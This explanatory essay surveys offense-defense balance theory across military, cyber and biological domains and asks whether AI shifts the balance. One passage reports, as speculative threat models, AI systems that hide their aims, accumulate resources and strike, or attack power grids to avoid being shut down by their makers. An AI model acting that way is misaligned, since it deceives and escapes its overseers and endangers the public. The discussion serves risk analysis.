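# Offense-defense balances across military, cyber and biological domains, and how they combine

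## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

The offense-defense balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. Political scientists have used the concept since the 1970s to explain why some periods see more wars and arms races than others, mostly with armies and territory in mind. More recently, people worried about advanced AI have also applied it to hacking and engineered disease.

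A state can be strong in one kind of conflict and helpless in another. Imagine a country with mountains along its borders and a good army behind them. Any neighbor that invaded would lose more than it gained. The country's banks, ministries and power grid run on well-maintained software, and a capable security service catches most intruders early. But it has no system for spotting a new pathogen, no stock of protective equipment and no way to produce a vaccine quickly. If someone released an engineered virus, one that a laboratory had altered to spread faster or kill more people, the country would have no defense against it.

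Is this country secure? Nobody could take it over. Somebody could still wreck it.

A domain is a field of conflict with its own means of attack and defense. Invasion belongs to the military domain, hacking to the cyber domain and epidemics to the biological domain. The mountain country is invented, but its uneven defenses are plausible. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an essay for the Existential Risk Observatory, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) rate biology as strongly favorable to attackers at present and cyber conflict as moderately so, while physical defense depends on the context. They call these ratings speculative and offer no measurements to support them. Still, few people who have looked at the three domains would expect the same balance in each.

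### A ratio of costs

An offense-defense balance is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing it, for a given attacker, defender and objective. Suppose a country defends a border province with $10 billion worth of troops and fortifications, and its neighbor would need $30 billion worth of forces to break through and take it. The balance is 3:1, which favors defense. If a group could start an epidemic for $1 million and preventing it would cost the government $3 million, the balance is 1:3, which favors offense.

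Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance in nearly the same way, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory relative to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They wrote partly to answer critics who doubted that anyone could measure it. Their definition fits the mountain country poorly, because a virus takes no territory. A definition that covers biology has to leave the objective open, so anyone who quotes a ratio has to say what the attacker was trying to achieve.

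The outcome of a conflict depends on how much each side can and will spend, as well as on the ratio between the costs of offense and defense. If an attacker must spend three dollars to overcome each dollar of defense, a defender with $10 billion still loses the province to a neighbor willing to spend $40 billion. If the defender must instead spend three dollars for every dollar the attacker spends, a government that can outspend a terrorist group a thousand times over can still afford to defend itself, provided it knows what to spend the money on.

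### Why defensive advantage lets rivals live side by side

Jervis (1978) gave the best-known reason to care about the ratio in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, counted that article among the most influential on international relations of the previous 25 years.

Jervis started from the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, even when it means no harm. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy big enough to do that inevitably threatened any country with colonies, overseas trade or an exposed coast. He argued that the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones and whether attack or defense has the advantage. When defense has the advantage, a state can make itself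 much safer while making its neighbors only a little less safe.

He put part of the point in dollars, asking whether a state has to spend more or less than one dollar to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack. If it has to spend less, an arms race runs down by itself. The examples here assume for simplicity that every new weapon can serve for attack or defense. At a balance of 3:1, $1 offsets $3 of a rival's spending, so if one state adds $90 million of forces, its rival can restore its own safety with $30 million. The first state answers with $10 million, and so on in shrinking steps, until the race stops after about $135 million in total spending. At 1:3, the same $90 million requires $270 million in reply, then $810 million, and the race continues until one state runs out of money or decides to attack.

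The other part is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to wait. If striking first is better, even a government that wants nothing from its neighbors has a reason to attack in a crisis, because it knows that they are making the same calculation. Jervis also expected wars in that case to be short and profitable for the winner, so states would keep large forces ready, line up allies in peacetime and read hostile intent into ambiguous signs. If waiting is better, a frightened state strengthens its defenses, which threatens no one and which any number of states can do at once.

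Jervis's main example is 1914. Bismarck's wars had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and most European leaders expected the next war to be the same. Each side believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. But trenches and machine guns gave defense an overwhelming advantage, and the armies suffered heavy losses for years over very little ground. If the governments had known this, Jervis thought, they would have rushed to man their own lines instead of marching on the enemy's. He conceded that war might have broken out anyway.

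Jervis's most important claim for the survival of many independent states is that when defense dominates, small and weak states can hold off larger ones, or at least make conquest not worthwhile. In the border province example, a state with a 3:1 defensive advantage can hold off a rival with nearly three times its military budget. Jervis concluded that if the advantage is great enough and the states are roughly equal in size, aggression becomes next to impossible and the lack of a world government hardly matters.

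Later formal work supports him about the safe end of the scale but finds a more complicated pattern elsewhere. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacks are difficult and a modest arsenal is enough to deter them. As offense gains, their welfare falls and then partly recovers. A very large shift toward defense therefore improves their welfare, but a small one may not.

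Jervis was writing about one domain. He did consider what would happen if military force stopped being usable, and he expected states to turn to nonmilitary instruments with less restraint. This did not trouble him much, because such instruments were "rarely powerful enough to threaten the vital interests of a major state." His lack of concern depends on that claim. The mountain country's vital interests are exposed to something other than an army, so it would still be in danger even if his reasoning about fortifications and armies is entirely right.

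### A plural order and its two endings

A plural order is a world in which several independent powers persist and none of them can impose its will on all the others. It need not be peaceful or fair, and the powers need not be equal.

People who want such an order to last chiefly want a safeguard against permanent rule by a single power. Governments make mistakes, and some are cruel. As long as there are several of them, people can flee a bad one, and rivals can outdo it or sometimes bring it down. A power that ruled everywhere would face no outside pressure. If it also had the technology to watch everyone and put down every revolt, people might never be able to correct its mistakes.

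The drawback of this safeguard is that, with no authority above them, states that would all prefer peace can still end up arming against one another, which is the problem Jervis started from. Someone who finds this drawback too serious might prefer a well-designed world government. Whether a plural order could last is a separate question, and the answer depends on the balance between attack and defense.

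Such an order can end by conquest, when one actor subdues all the rest, or by destruction, when the actors themselves collapse. Conquest requires far more, because a conqueror has to defeat its rivals and hold on to what it takes before the remaining powers combine against it. Destruction requires no occupation or administration. Whoever released the virus in the mountain country would not need to send soldiers across the border, and probably could not govern the country afterwards.

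Jervis argues that destruction has so far been the lesser worry because states are much harder to destroy than people are to kill. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that there is a great deal of ruin in a nation. A country can lose battles, provinces and much of its wealth and still survive. It is less clear that this resilience extends to biological threats, because an epidemic harms a state through its people.

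The two endings can also overlap. An actor able to destroy its rivals may get them to submit by threatening to do so. Fear alone can also reduce the number of powers. Jervis noted that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to join a larger and safer unit. If all states merged for protection, the plural order would end without a war.

### States, small groups and AI systems

The ratio is always for a given attacker, so it matters who might attack. Potential attackers differ greatly in what they can afford and what they want.

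States are the attackers Jervis had in mind. They have armies, taxes and officials, so they are the obvious candidates to attempt conquest. They also have territory and populations of their own to lose. A government that released a contagious virus in a neighboring country would have to expect it to spread back across the border.

Small groups, such as terrorist organizations, have far less money and could hardly rule the world if they defeated it, but they can choose their target. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, recall that after its bomb at a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, the Irish Republican Army said it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky every time. In their model, the government succeeds only if it stops every attack on every target, while the group needs a single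 success. This may not describe a whole country, since most successful terrorist attacks leave the state standing, but it is a fair description when one success could be catastrophic.

AI systems acting without authorization are the newest candidates and the least certain. An AI system acts without authorization when it pursues aims that nobody responsible for it approved. If a government or a terrorist group directs an AI to attack, the government or the group is the attacker and the AI is its weapon. Otto and SammyDMartin describe two ways an unauthorized attack could happen. A system might gain a role in the economy, and perhaps in government and the armed forces, hide its aims, gather resources and strike once it is strong enough. Or a weaker system might strike early, during its development or soon after, by exploiting flaws in power grids and financial networks, perhaps because it expected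 its makers to shut it down otherwise. They acknowledge that no historical examples exist and that the scenarios rest on extrapolation, analogy and thought experiments.

They also point to an asymmetry that the cost ratio can easily miss. An AI defending a company or a country has to obey the law but can count on legitimate funds and the cooperation of the authorities, while an AI attacking it can steal money and take over other people's servers. It is hard to say in general which advantage is worth more, but both change what an attack costs, so a ratio worked out for a rival state cannot be applied to an AI system without adjustment. Such a system might seek control or merely cause collapse, so it is relevant to both endings.

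### Hirshleifer's island

Even with a ratio for every domain and attacker, we would still need a rule for combining them. Two simple rules mark the extremes. Both come from economics, where Jack Hirshleifer set them out in 1983 to describe how people supply a good they all share.

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells the example of Anarchia, a low-lying island threatened by the sea. Each inhabitant can build a dike along his own stretch of coast. Water that comes over the lowest dike floods the whole island, so the lowest dike sets everyone's protection. If three islanders build to four meters, four meters and one meter, the island has one meter of protection. Raising the low dike to two meters would double that protection, while raising the other two to six meters would add nothing.

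This is the weakest-link rule, which Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes as X = min(x₁, x₂, …), where X is the protection available to the community and each x is one person's contribution. The best-shot rule replaces the minimum with the maximum, so only the largest contribution counts. Asteroid defense works roughly like this, since one successful deflection would save everybody however many other attempts failed. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates both rules with city walls. A city with a single wall is only as safe as the wall's lowest point, whereas in a city with several concentric walls, the highest may be the only one that matters.

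Plenty of cases fit neither rule. Sometimes contributions add up, as when countries cut greenhouse gas emissions, an example from a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article on asteroid defense. Hirshleifer also allowed for mixtures, in which each contribution gets a weight based on its rank from smallest to largest, and the weighted contributions are added. The result is the weakest-link rule if the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the others zero, and a plain sum if all the weights are one.

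Applied to domains, the weakest-link rule makes overall security equal to security in the worst-defended domain, and the best-shot rule makes it equal to security in the best-defended one. The mountain country has weak biological defenses, so it is hardly safe at all under the weakest-link rule, but under the best-shot rule it is as safe as its mountains make it.

The analogy is not exact. Hirshleifer asked whether many islanders, each building one dike, would build enough, whereas a state facing attack in three domains owns all three stretches of coast and can move money between them. A more serious problem for the weakest-link rule is that one low dike floods the whole island, and it takes an argument to show that failure in one domain does the same to a state. Brooks pointed out that even on the island, a neighbor's low dike need not flood everyone, because an islander can build a dike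 around his whole plot, including the side facing his neighbor. On a square island that two people split down the middle, a shared dike takes four lengths of wall. If one person encloses his own half and the other then uses the dividing wall to enclose the rest, they build five lengths between them, so separate protection is possible but costs more.

A failure of defense in one domain might likewise not spread to a state's other domains. If an epidemic left the state's army able to fight and its networks running, the biological attack would have done terrible harm without opening the way to conquest. If the epidemic left too few people to fight or run the networks, the state's military and cyber defenses would fail too. For each kind of attacker, and for both conquest and destruction, the question is whether a lasting plural order needs defense to have the advantage in every domain, or whether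 strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another.

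## Why one conflict has more than one balance

Two countries fighting with ordinary armies can have several offense-defense balances between them, depending on who attacks, what the attacker wants and where the fighting takes place. Combining domains is harder because each domain may have more than one balance.

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1*, a 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct, explains this with three invented countries. Countryland is flat, Nationplace is mountainous and Stateground has long coasts. Countryland might use the same tanks in three different wars, but the balance would be different in each. If it invades Nationplace to seize half its territory, it has to spend three times what Nationplace spends on stopping it, so the balance is 3:1. If it wants all of Nationplace, the balance drops to 1:1, because Nationplace has a small population and would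 have to spread its troops too thin. If it invades Stateground instead, it has to spend only half as much as Stateground spends on defense, so the balance is 1:2.

The 1:1 figure makes sense if Nationplace means to hold every place that Countryland attacks, even though an army that can take all of a country can take half of it by stopping early. Nationplace can mass its troops in the passes against a thrust through the mountains, but it has to guard the whole border against an attack from every side. Suppose Nationplace has $20 billion worth of forces and Countryland has $50 billion. Countryland would need $60 billion to get through the passes at 3:1, so it would fail there, but it needs only a little over $20 billion to win along the whole border at 1:1. The Course Correct warns that if Nationplace makes itself only somewhat harder to attack, it may push Countryland toward the larger invasion.

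Nationplace's preparations could also set off a security dilemma with Stateground, which has no part in the conflict. Stateground is already vulnerable and might respond by building an army that can attack.

### When both sides would rather attack

In these examples Countryland always attacks. Real rivals can usually choose whether to attack or defend, so The Course Correct next supposes that Nationplace wants half of Countryland. Countryland is exposed and Nationplace has built its forces for attack, so every $1 that Nationplace spends on the invasion would cost Countryland $6 to stop. The two countries now have two balances in a single domain, 3:1 when Countryland attacks and 1:6 when Nationplace does.

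Countryland is at a disadvantage whether it attacks or defends, but the disadvantage is larger when it defends. If Nationplace has $1 billion worth of forces, Countryland needs $3 billion worth to beat them when they defend at home and $6 billion worth to hold them off when they invade. With $4 billion, Countryland could therefore win a war by attacking first but lose it by waiting for Nationplace to invade.

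Nationplace also does better by attacking, even though it needs less money than Countryland whether it attacks or defends. Suppose Countryland has $6 billion worth of forces. Nationplace needs $2 billion to stop those forces if they invade, but only $1 billion to defeat them if they stay on the defensive. With $1.5 billion, Nationplace could win by attacking but lose by waiting for Countryland to invade.

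The compound balance is the product of the two balances in a rivalry, one for each side as attacker. In this example it is 3:1 × 1:6 = 3:6, or 1:2. Below 1:1, attack is the better value for both sides, and above 1:1, defense is. The two countries always agree because both are comparing the same two balances. For each unit the other spends, Countryland must spend six on defense or three on attack, and Nationplace must spend a third on defense or a sixth on attack, so defense costs each of them twice as much as attack. The Course Correct credits the measure to Glaser and Kaufmann and explains it as comparative advantage, the idea from trade theory that what a country should do depends on what it is relatively good at.

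A government that would rather attack than defend may still prefer peace to both. The calculation also assumes that the rival has the same money to spend either way, and that a government values taking half of a neighbor's land as much as keeping half of its own, which few governments do. The Course Correct accepts that "game theory and context" decide who, if anyone, strikes first. Still, in a crisis, if each government thinks war is coming anyway, a compound balance of 1:2 gives both a reason to strike first.

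Countryland can remove that reason by fortifying its border. If the fortifications shift the balance for Nationplace's attack from 1:6 to 1:3, the compound balance becomes 1:1 and neither side has a cost reason to prefer attack. The Course Correct describes fortifications strong enough to shift it to 1:1, which makes the compound balance 3:1, so both sides would rather defend. It also describes how the same fortifications could tempt Stateground.

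If Nationplace builds the fortifications instead, and raises the cost of Countryland's attack from 3:1 to 6:1, the compound balance again becomes 1:1. Yet Countryland is as exposed as before, because it must still spend $6 to stop each $1 of invasion. The compound balance measures how tempting attack is compared with defense, but a country's chance of surviving an invasion depends on the balance when its enemy attacks. A plural order can fail because both sides are tempted to start a war, or because one side cannot defend itself once a war has started.

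The compound balance also requires two opponents who can attack each other. A lone terrorist with a virus has no country to invade, and The Course Correct accepts that it makes sense to treat the government as the defender there. It argues that a well-funded terrorist group or an AI system with its own aims would be different, because a government might see a chance to strike before the threat grew.

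### The argument over offensive and defensive weapons

Weapons alone don't decide the balance, because the same technology can help both attackers and defenders. Railroads and tanks let armies move faster, so people expect them to favor attackers, but a defender can use trains to rush reserves to wherever the line is giving way. People expect machine guns and modern artillery to favor defenders because they kill soldiers who leave cover, but an attacker also needs artillery to break up the trenches ahead.

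In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), Levy found that writers used the term "offense-defense balance" for several different things, including the ease of taking territory, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender and the incentive to strike first. He concluded that the idea was too vague to support a theory.

*Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber, 2000) examines four major changes in military technology since 1850 (railroads, better artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons). Lieber grants that a technology can occasionally favor attack or defense. His main objection is that beliefs about such an advantage have little effect on whether wars happen. If he is right, Jervis's account of 1914 is doubtful, because it depends on what governments believed about attack and defense. Lieber's finding is weaker evidence against the idea that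 defensive advantage helps states survive, because a fortified border can stop an army even if its generals never thought about the balance.

Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, gave more weight to how armies fight. He developed the argument in his 2004 book *Military Power*, arguing that how commanders use their forces matters as much as the size of those forces and the quality of their technology. Defenders arranged in depth, with reserves ready to counterattack, can inflict heavy losses on an invader. The same troops waiting in a thin line are easier to break through. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, but France fell in six weeks.

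Defenders of the theory replied that such cases call for a more careful definition. In *Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics* (1995), Lynn-Jones argued for a narrow balance that concerns technology alone. The analyst holds everything else fixed, including the terrain and the size and skill of the armies, and asks how a new technology changes the cost of attack relative to defense. Mountains that favor a defender do so both before and after the invention of the tank, so they need not distort the comparison.

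Glaser and Kaufmann include more factors in the ratio. They work out a balance for a particular pair of states, so the terrain between them and the size of their forces help determine what an attack would cost. They also assume that each side uses its forces as well as it can, so the balance doesn't change if an army does badly because its generals are incompetent.

Van Evera (1998) gives the broadest definition of the balance in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, combining technology, doctrine, geography, society and diplomacy. He argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. His critics answered that his balance includes nearly everything that makes conquest easy, so nobody can measure it and his main prediction is close to a tautology.

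The journal that had published both 1998 articles then printed an exchange of letters, *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (1998). Davis, Finel and Goddard challenged the two definitions, and Glaser, Kaufmann and Van Evera defended them, but the exchange settled little. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) reports the complaint that Glaser and Kaufmann still mix up the balance with power and skill, and that they neglect how each side's choices in war affect the other's. It also cites Fearon, Biddle and Lieber, who tested whether various versions of the balance could explain the results of battles or the frequency of wars. All three concluded that the theory failed. At a conference in September 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that it was time to give up on the theory.

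Lynn-Jones did not go that far, but he conceded a good deal to the critics by telling scholars to stop looking for "the" balance. He thought there could be different balances for the whole world, a region and a pair of states, each with its own causes and effects.

The pair-by-pair definition that Glaser and Kaufmann use seems the best of these for comparing domains, because an analyst can at least try to estimate the cost of a particular attack on a particular defender. But the estimate may not apply to any other pair. A ratio for France and Germany in 1940 is not much help with India and Pakistan today, and even less with a hacker and a bank. An estimate that assumes competent generals would also have misled anyone who relied on it in France.

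### Taking, destroying and striking first

"Offense has the advantage" can mean that territory is easy to take and hold, that things are easy to destroy, or that whoever strikes first benefits. In a war between armies, all three are often true at once. An army that can break through quickly can seize a province, destroy what stands in its way and gain by moving before the other side is ready.

Nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a country but hard to conquer one. If one country fires 100 warheads at another's cities and the defenses stop 90 of them, ten still get through. But an invader has to expect the defender to use its nuclear weapons before giving up its independence, and nobody has ever conquered a country that had them. Nuclear weapons don't protect every outlying possession, though. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, before losing them again.

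Whether a country gains by striking first depends on details unrelated to how much damage a warhead does to a city. Two countries might each have 100 single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and need two warheads to destroy one silo. A country that fired all 100 missiles would destroy 50 silos. It would then have no missiles left, while its enemy would have 50.

If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve, so striking first looks like a way to win. It no longer does if both countries move enough of their missiles onto submarines that the other side can't find, because each then has a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can retaliate after an enemy's first attack. None of these changes makes the cities easier to protect.

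The Course Correct lists missile defenses among the defensive technologies that can make war more likely, even though interceptors only shoot down incoming missiles. A shield that would fail against 100 missiles might stop the five that survived a first strike. A government with such a shield would have more reason to strike first, and its rival would have more reason to fear that it might.

Labeling nuclear weapons as simply favoring offense or defense would hide what matters most about them for a plural order. They help protect states from conquest but leave those states open to destruction. The danger that someone will use them depends partly on whether either side can disarm the other by striking first.

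### Putting two ratios on the same footing

The earlier examples of the border province and the epidemic had balances of 3:1 and 1:3. Their product, 1:1, is not a compound balance, because a compound balance describes two rivals who could each attack the other. In these examples, one attacker was a neighboring state that wanted land and the other was a group that wanted to start an epidemic. The country's strength in one domain doesn't cancel its weakness in the other, since stopping the neighbor does nothing to stop the group. Comparing the two domains requires knowing whether the same attacker could act in both, and whether it wants to govern the country or ruin it.

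Analysts also have to decide what counts as a cost to the attacker. If they count only the attacker's own forces, nuclear weapons add little to the cost of an invasion. If they also count the cities the invader could lose to retaliation, conquering a nuclear power is among the most costly things a state could attempt. Analysts who count retaliation in the military domain have to count it in the biological domain too, where a terrorist group may have no cities to lose.

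The definition of "successful" also has to specify a probability. If a $1 million attempt to start an epidemic works one time in ten, the group should expect to spend about $10 million for each epidemic it causes. The defender may be able to halve the chance of an epidemic cheaply, but bringing it close to zero could be very expensive. The ratios for the border and the epidemic are comparable only if both use the same chance of success and the same standard of prevention.

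The last thing to specify is the period over which spending is counted. The defender has to be ready all the time because the attacker can choose when to attack. If the $3 million that prevents an epidemic buys one year of protection, and the group attacks once in 20 years, the government spends $60 million against the group's $1 million, and the balance is 1:60 instead of 1:3. Fortifications also need soldiers and repairs every year, so the 3:1 balance at the border would shrink if the neighbor had to raise its army only for the invasion.

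## Whether AI has a single offense-defense balance

People debating AI often ask whether it favors offense or defense without naming an attacker, a defender, an objective or a time period.

The idea of a single offense-defense balance makes more sense for a weapon than for AI, which mostly works through other technologies. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in comparing AI to electricity rather than nuclear weapons. Both call AI a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy and that changes many other technologies. Nobody in 1940 could have usefully said whether electricity favored offense, because it powered both the radar stations that warned of bombers and the factories that built the bombers.

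Lonergan sorts the military uses of AI into intelligence analysis, advice to decision-makers, weapons such as drones, and cyber operations, and she doesn't expect them all to affect deterrence in the same way. For example, AI could make submarines that carry nuclear missiles easier or harder to find. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI might locate them, which would threaten a country's second-strike force. Lonergan cites Edward Geist, who argues that AI may be better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception. If he is right, AI could help the submarines stay hidden.

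A single AI system can also favor offense in one use and defense in another, as *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) points out. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, helps researchers find new treatments but might also help someone design a harmful biological agent. The paper treats society as a whole as the defender and lists six factors that influence whether harmful or protective uses spread: what a system can do, who has access to it, how easily people can modify it, how its makers release it, what safeguards they add, and the social and political setting.

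Most of these factors can help both offense and defense. If a company publishes a model that anyone can modify, security teams can adapt it to detect intrusions and criminals can adapt it to write fraudulent messages. The list is useful for studying a particular system, but it can't be used to determine the balance for AI as a whole. Corsi and colleagues think that offensive uses are often easier to develop, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Almost anyone can make a convincing fake video, while countering fakes requires many platforms to work together. They don't measure how strong this tendency is.

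### Forty-four effects in one domain

The question remains open even within a single domain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, and may need to succeed only once. Defenders design the networks that attackers have to cross, and can monitor them and put several barriers in the way.

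Lohn then asked how AI might strengthen or weaken each argument. He did the same for 48 broader claims about cyber conflict that Jervis had helped to compile. He identified 44 expected effects of AI, some of which help attackers while others help defenders.

A summary by CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, gives examples. AI will make the digital world larger and more complicated, so defenders will have more to protect, but it may leave them with fewer network connections to monitor. It could take over tasks in which people make well-known mistakes, but attackers can often manipulate AI systems. A company that lets AI run its machinery and removes the manual controls may find it harder to keep operating during an attack.

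The effects also depend on how good AI becomes and who can use it. Lohn considers four levels of progress, from assistants that need close supervision to systems better than any human expert. He combines these with three degrees of access, from a few firms controlling the best models to models that anyone can run. Expert-level AI could give a small hospital the kind of security staff that only large firms can afford, but also give a small gang the skills of a national intelligence agency.

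Writers on cyber conflict disagree about what the offense-defense balance measures. Lohn found them using the term for spending, damage, the power to coerce, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million. Lohn concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable.

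Lohn found the 44 effects by structured brainstorming and calls his assessments preliminary, so the count is not a measurement. But his conclusion would hold even if the list were much shorter. If AI had only two real effects, one that helped gangs attack hospitals and one that helped banks keep out foreign spies, there would still be no sensible way to add them up.

### When both sides can do more

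Some general claims about AI may still be possible, based on how it changes the quantity of force. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, distinguish new kinds of force from larger amounts of an existing kind. The effects of a new kind are hard to forecast, partly because armies learn to use it by trial and error. Growth in quantity is easier to analyze, and AI may cause a lot of it through larger drone swarms and tools that find more software flaws.

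A ratio such as 3:1 usually implies that the balance is the same at every level of spending. If $3 million of offense is just enough to overcome $1 million of defense, then $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this is often wrong. The Maginot Line, France's fortifications before the Second World War, left the Belgian border uncovered, partly because of the cost. They suggest that if France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap and defense might have done much better.

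They model this with a contest success function, a formula that turns the efforts of attacker and defender into the attacker's expected success. For hacking, success means acquiring zero-days, which are software flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Let N be the number of flaws in a program, A the attacker's effort and D the defender's effort, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average. The expected number of zero-days is:

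S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

Suppose a program has ten flaws. If each side finds one, the defender has a 90 percent chance of having missed the attacker's flaw, so the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. If each finds five, the defender has probably missed about half of the attacker's five. If each finds all ten, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. The table also shows how much effort the attacker would need to expect one zero-day, and the resulting balance.

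| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker matches it | Attacker's effort for one zero-day | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1:1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.6:1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4:1 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.6:1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.1:1 |

The balance shifts toward offense until the defender has found half the flaws, then shifts back toward defense. Once the defender's effort exceeds nine, the attacker's expected number of zero-days stays below one, however much effort the attacker makes.

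At a border, too, equal growth in both armies can help the invader at first and the defender later. Suppose an invader can cross at ten places, with room for at most 10,000 attacking soldiers at each, and loses two soldiers for every defender it has to overcome. If each side has 10,000 soldiers, the defender has to spread its soldiers out, 1,000 to a crossing. The invader sends everyone to one crossing, loses 2,000 and gets 8,000 through. With 20,000 soldiers on each side, the invader fills two crossings and gets 12,000 through. With 40,000, it fills four but gets only 8,000 through. With 50,000, nobody gets through, because the defender can put 5,000 soldiers at every crossing.

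In both cases, a small increase on each side mostly helps the attacker, who can concentrate on gaps in the defense, while a large enough increase lets the defender close those gaps. If AI multiplies what both sides can do, it might therefore help attackers at first and defenders eventually.

### What the scaling result depends on

The software model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe examined each assumption and concluded that reasonable changes to it don't alter the basic mechanism. If both sides use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than in the table.

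New flaws could be a bigger problem, because defenders reach the bottom of the table only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them, and AI is also helping people write more software. A company that finds eight of ten flaws and then releases an update that adds ten more has found only eight of 20.

The model also equates finding a flaw with fixing it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power grids and water systems often run for years on software with known flaws. Operators can't always stop the equipment to install a fix, and sometimes the firm that wrote the software has gone out of business. If a water company knows about all ten flaws in its software but can fix only five, an attacker who finds all ten can still use the other five.

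Missile defense is an exception to the pattern for a different reason. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. On average, two missiles out of 10 will get through, and 20 out of 100, so the ship is worse off when missiles and interceptors increase in equal numbers. To block every path, it would need so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way long before every path was closed. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work, so their result is no reason for optimism about biology.

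Even where the model fits, it doesn't show whether the next improvement in AI will help attackers or defenders. That depends on how many flaws the defender has found and how many are left, and real defenders don't know how many they have missed.

### Who gets a capability first

In these examples, both sides improve at the same time. In practice, some people get better AI sooner than others, and a defender who gets it first may be able to prepare.

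Training an AI model to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that as training gets cheaper, more people can afford any given capability, but the biggest spenders can also afford better models than before. The biggest spenders therefore usually reach each new capability first.

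Suppose a dangerous hacking ability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train, and a criminal group has $1 million to spend. If costs fell as fast as they did for the image classifier, the group would have to wait about five years before it could afford to train a model with the same ability. In the meantime, the leading developer could use its own model to find and repair the flaws that the group's model would later look for. The wait would end immediately if the developer published the model or someone stole it.

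A head start matters less if better models stop being more useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so no developer can have much of a lead in it now. If hacking reached a similar ceiling, criminals could eventually have models about as good as the defender's, although a rich defender could still run many more copies.

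They are more worried about biotechnology. Even with an excellent protein model, defenders might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. The biggest spenders would also not necessarily discover the danger first. Training AlphaFold took roughly a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3, so a much smaller organization might be able to train a specialized biological model.

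Defenders also have to use the time well. AI companies may have no commercial reason to protect a water system, so Pilz and colleagues expect that governments may have to pay them to do it. Software that defends a sensitive network may need legal permission to enter it and to act without a person approving each step.

This assumes that whoever is ahead wants to protect others. If the leading developer works for a government that wants to dominate its rivals, the same head start can help it attack them. Pilz and colleagues note that in direct competition, even a small advantage can bring very large gains. A long lead for one country could therefore help stop terrorists but also make it harder to keep power spread among many actors.

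### Why the historical record looks so stable

Some technology optimists doubt that AI will upset the offense-defense balance, because earlier technologies don't seem to have done so. Armies went from swords to airstrikes between 1400 and 2013. The share of the world's population that died in war each year varied enormously over that period but showed almost no long-run trend. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without letting hackers take over the internet. The optimists add that US military spending on cybersecurity rose by only about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

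They attribute this to adaptation. Accurate rifles let an assassin shoot a president from half a kilometer away, so bodyguards began using armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any effective protection that cost less than losing the carrier. Attackers also have to protect themselves and keep what they take, so a technology that makes attack easier may not leave them better off.

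These facts mainly concern how much harm people suffer, which can stay the same while the offense-defense balance changes. A president behind bulletproof glass may be as safe as his predecessors were without it, but protecting him costs more, so the balance has shifted toward offense when measured as a cost ratio.

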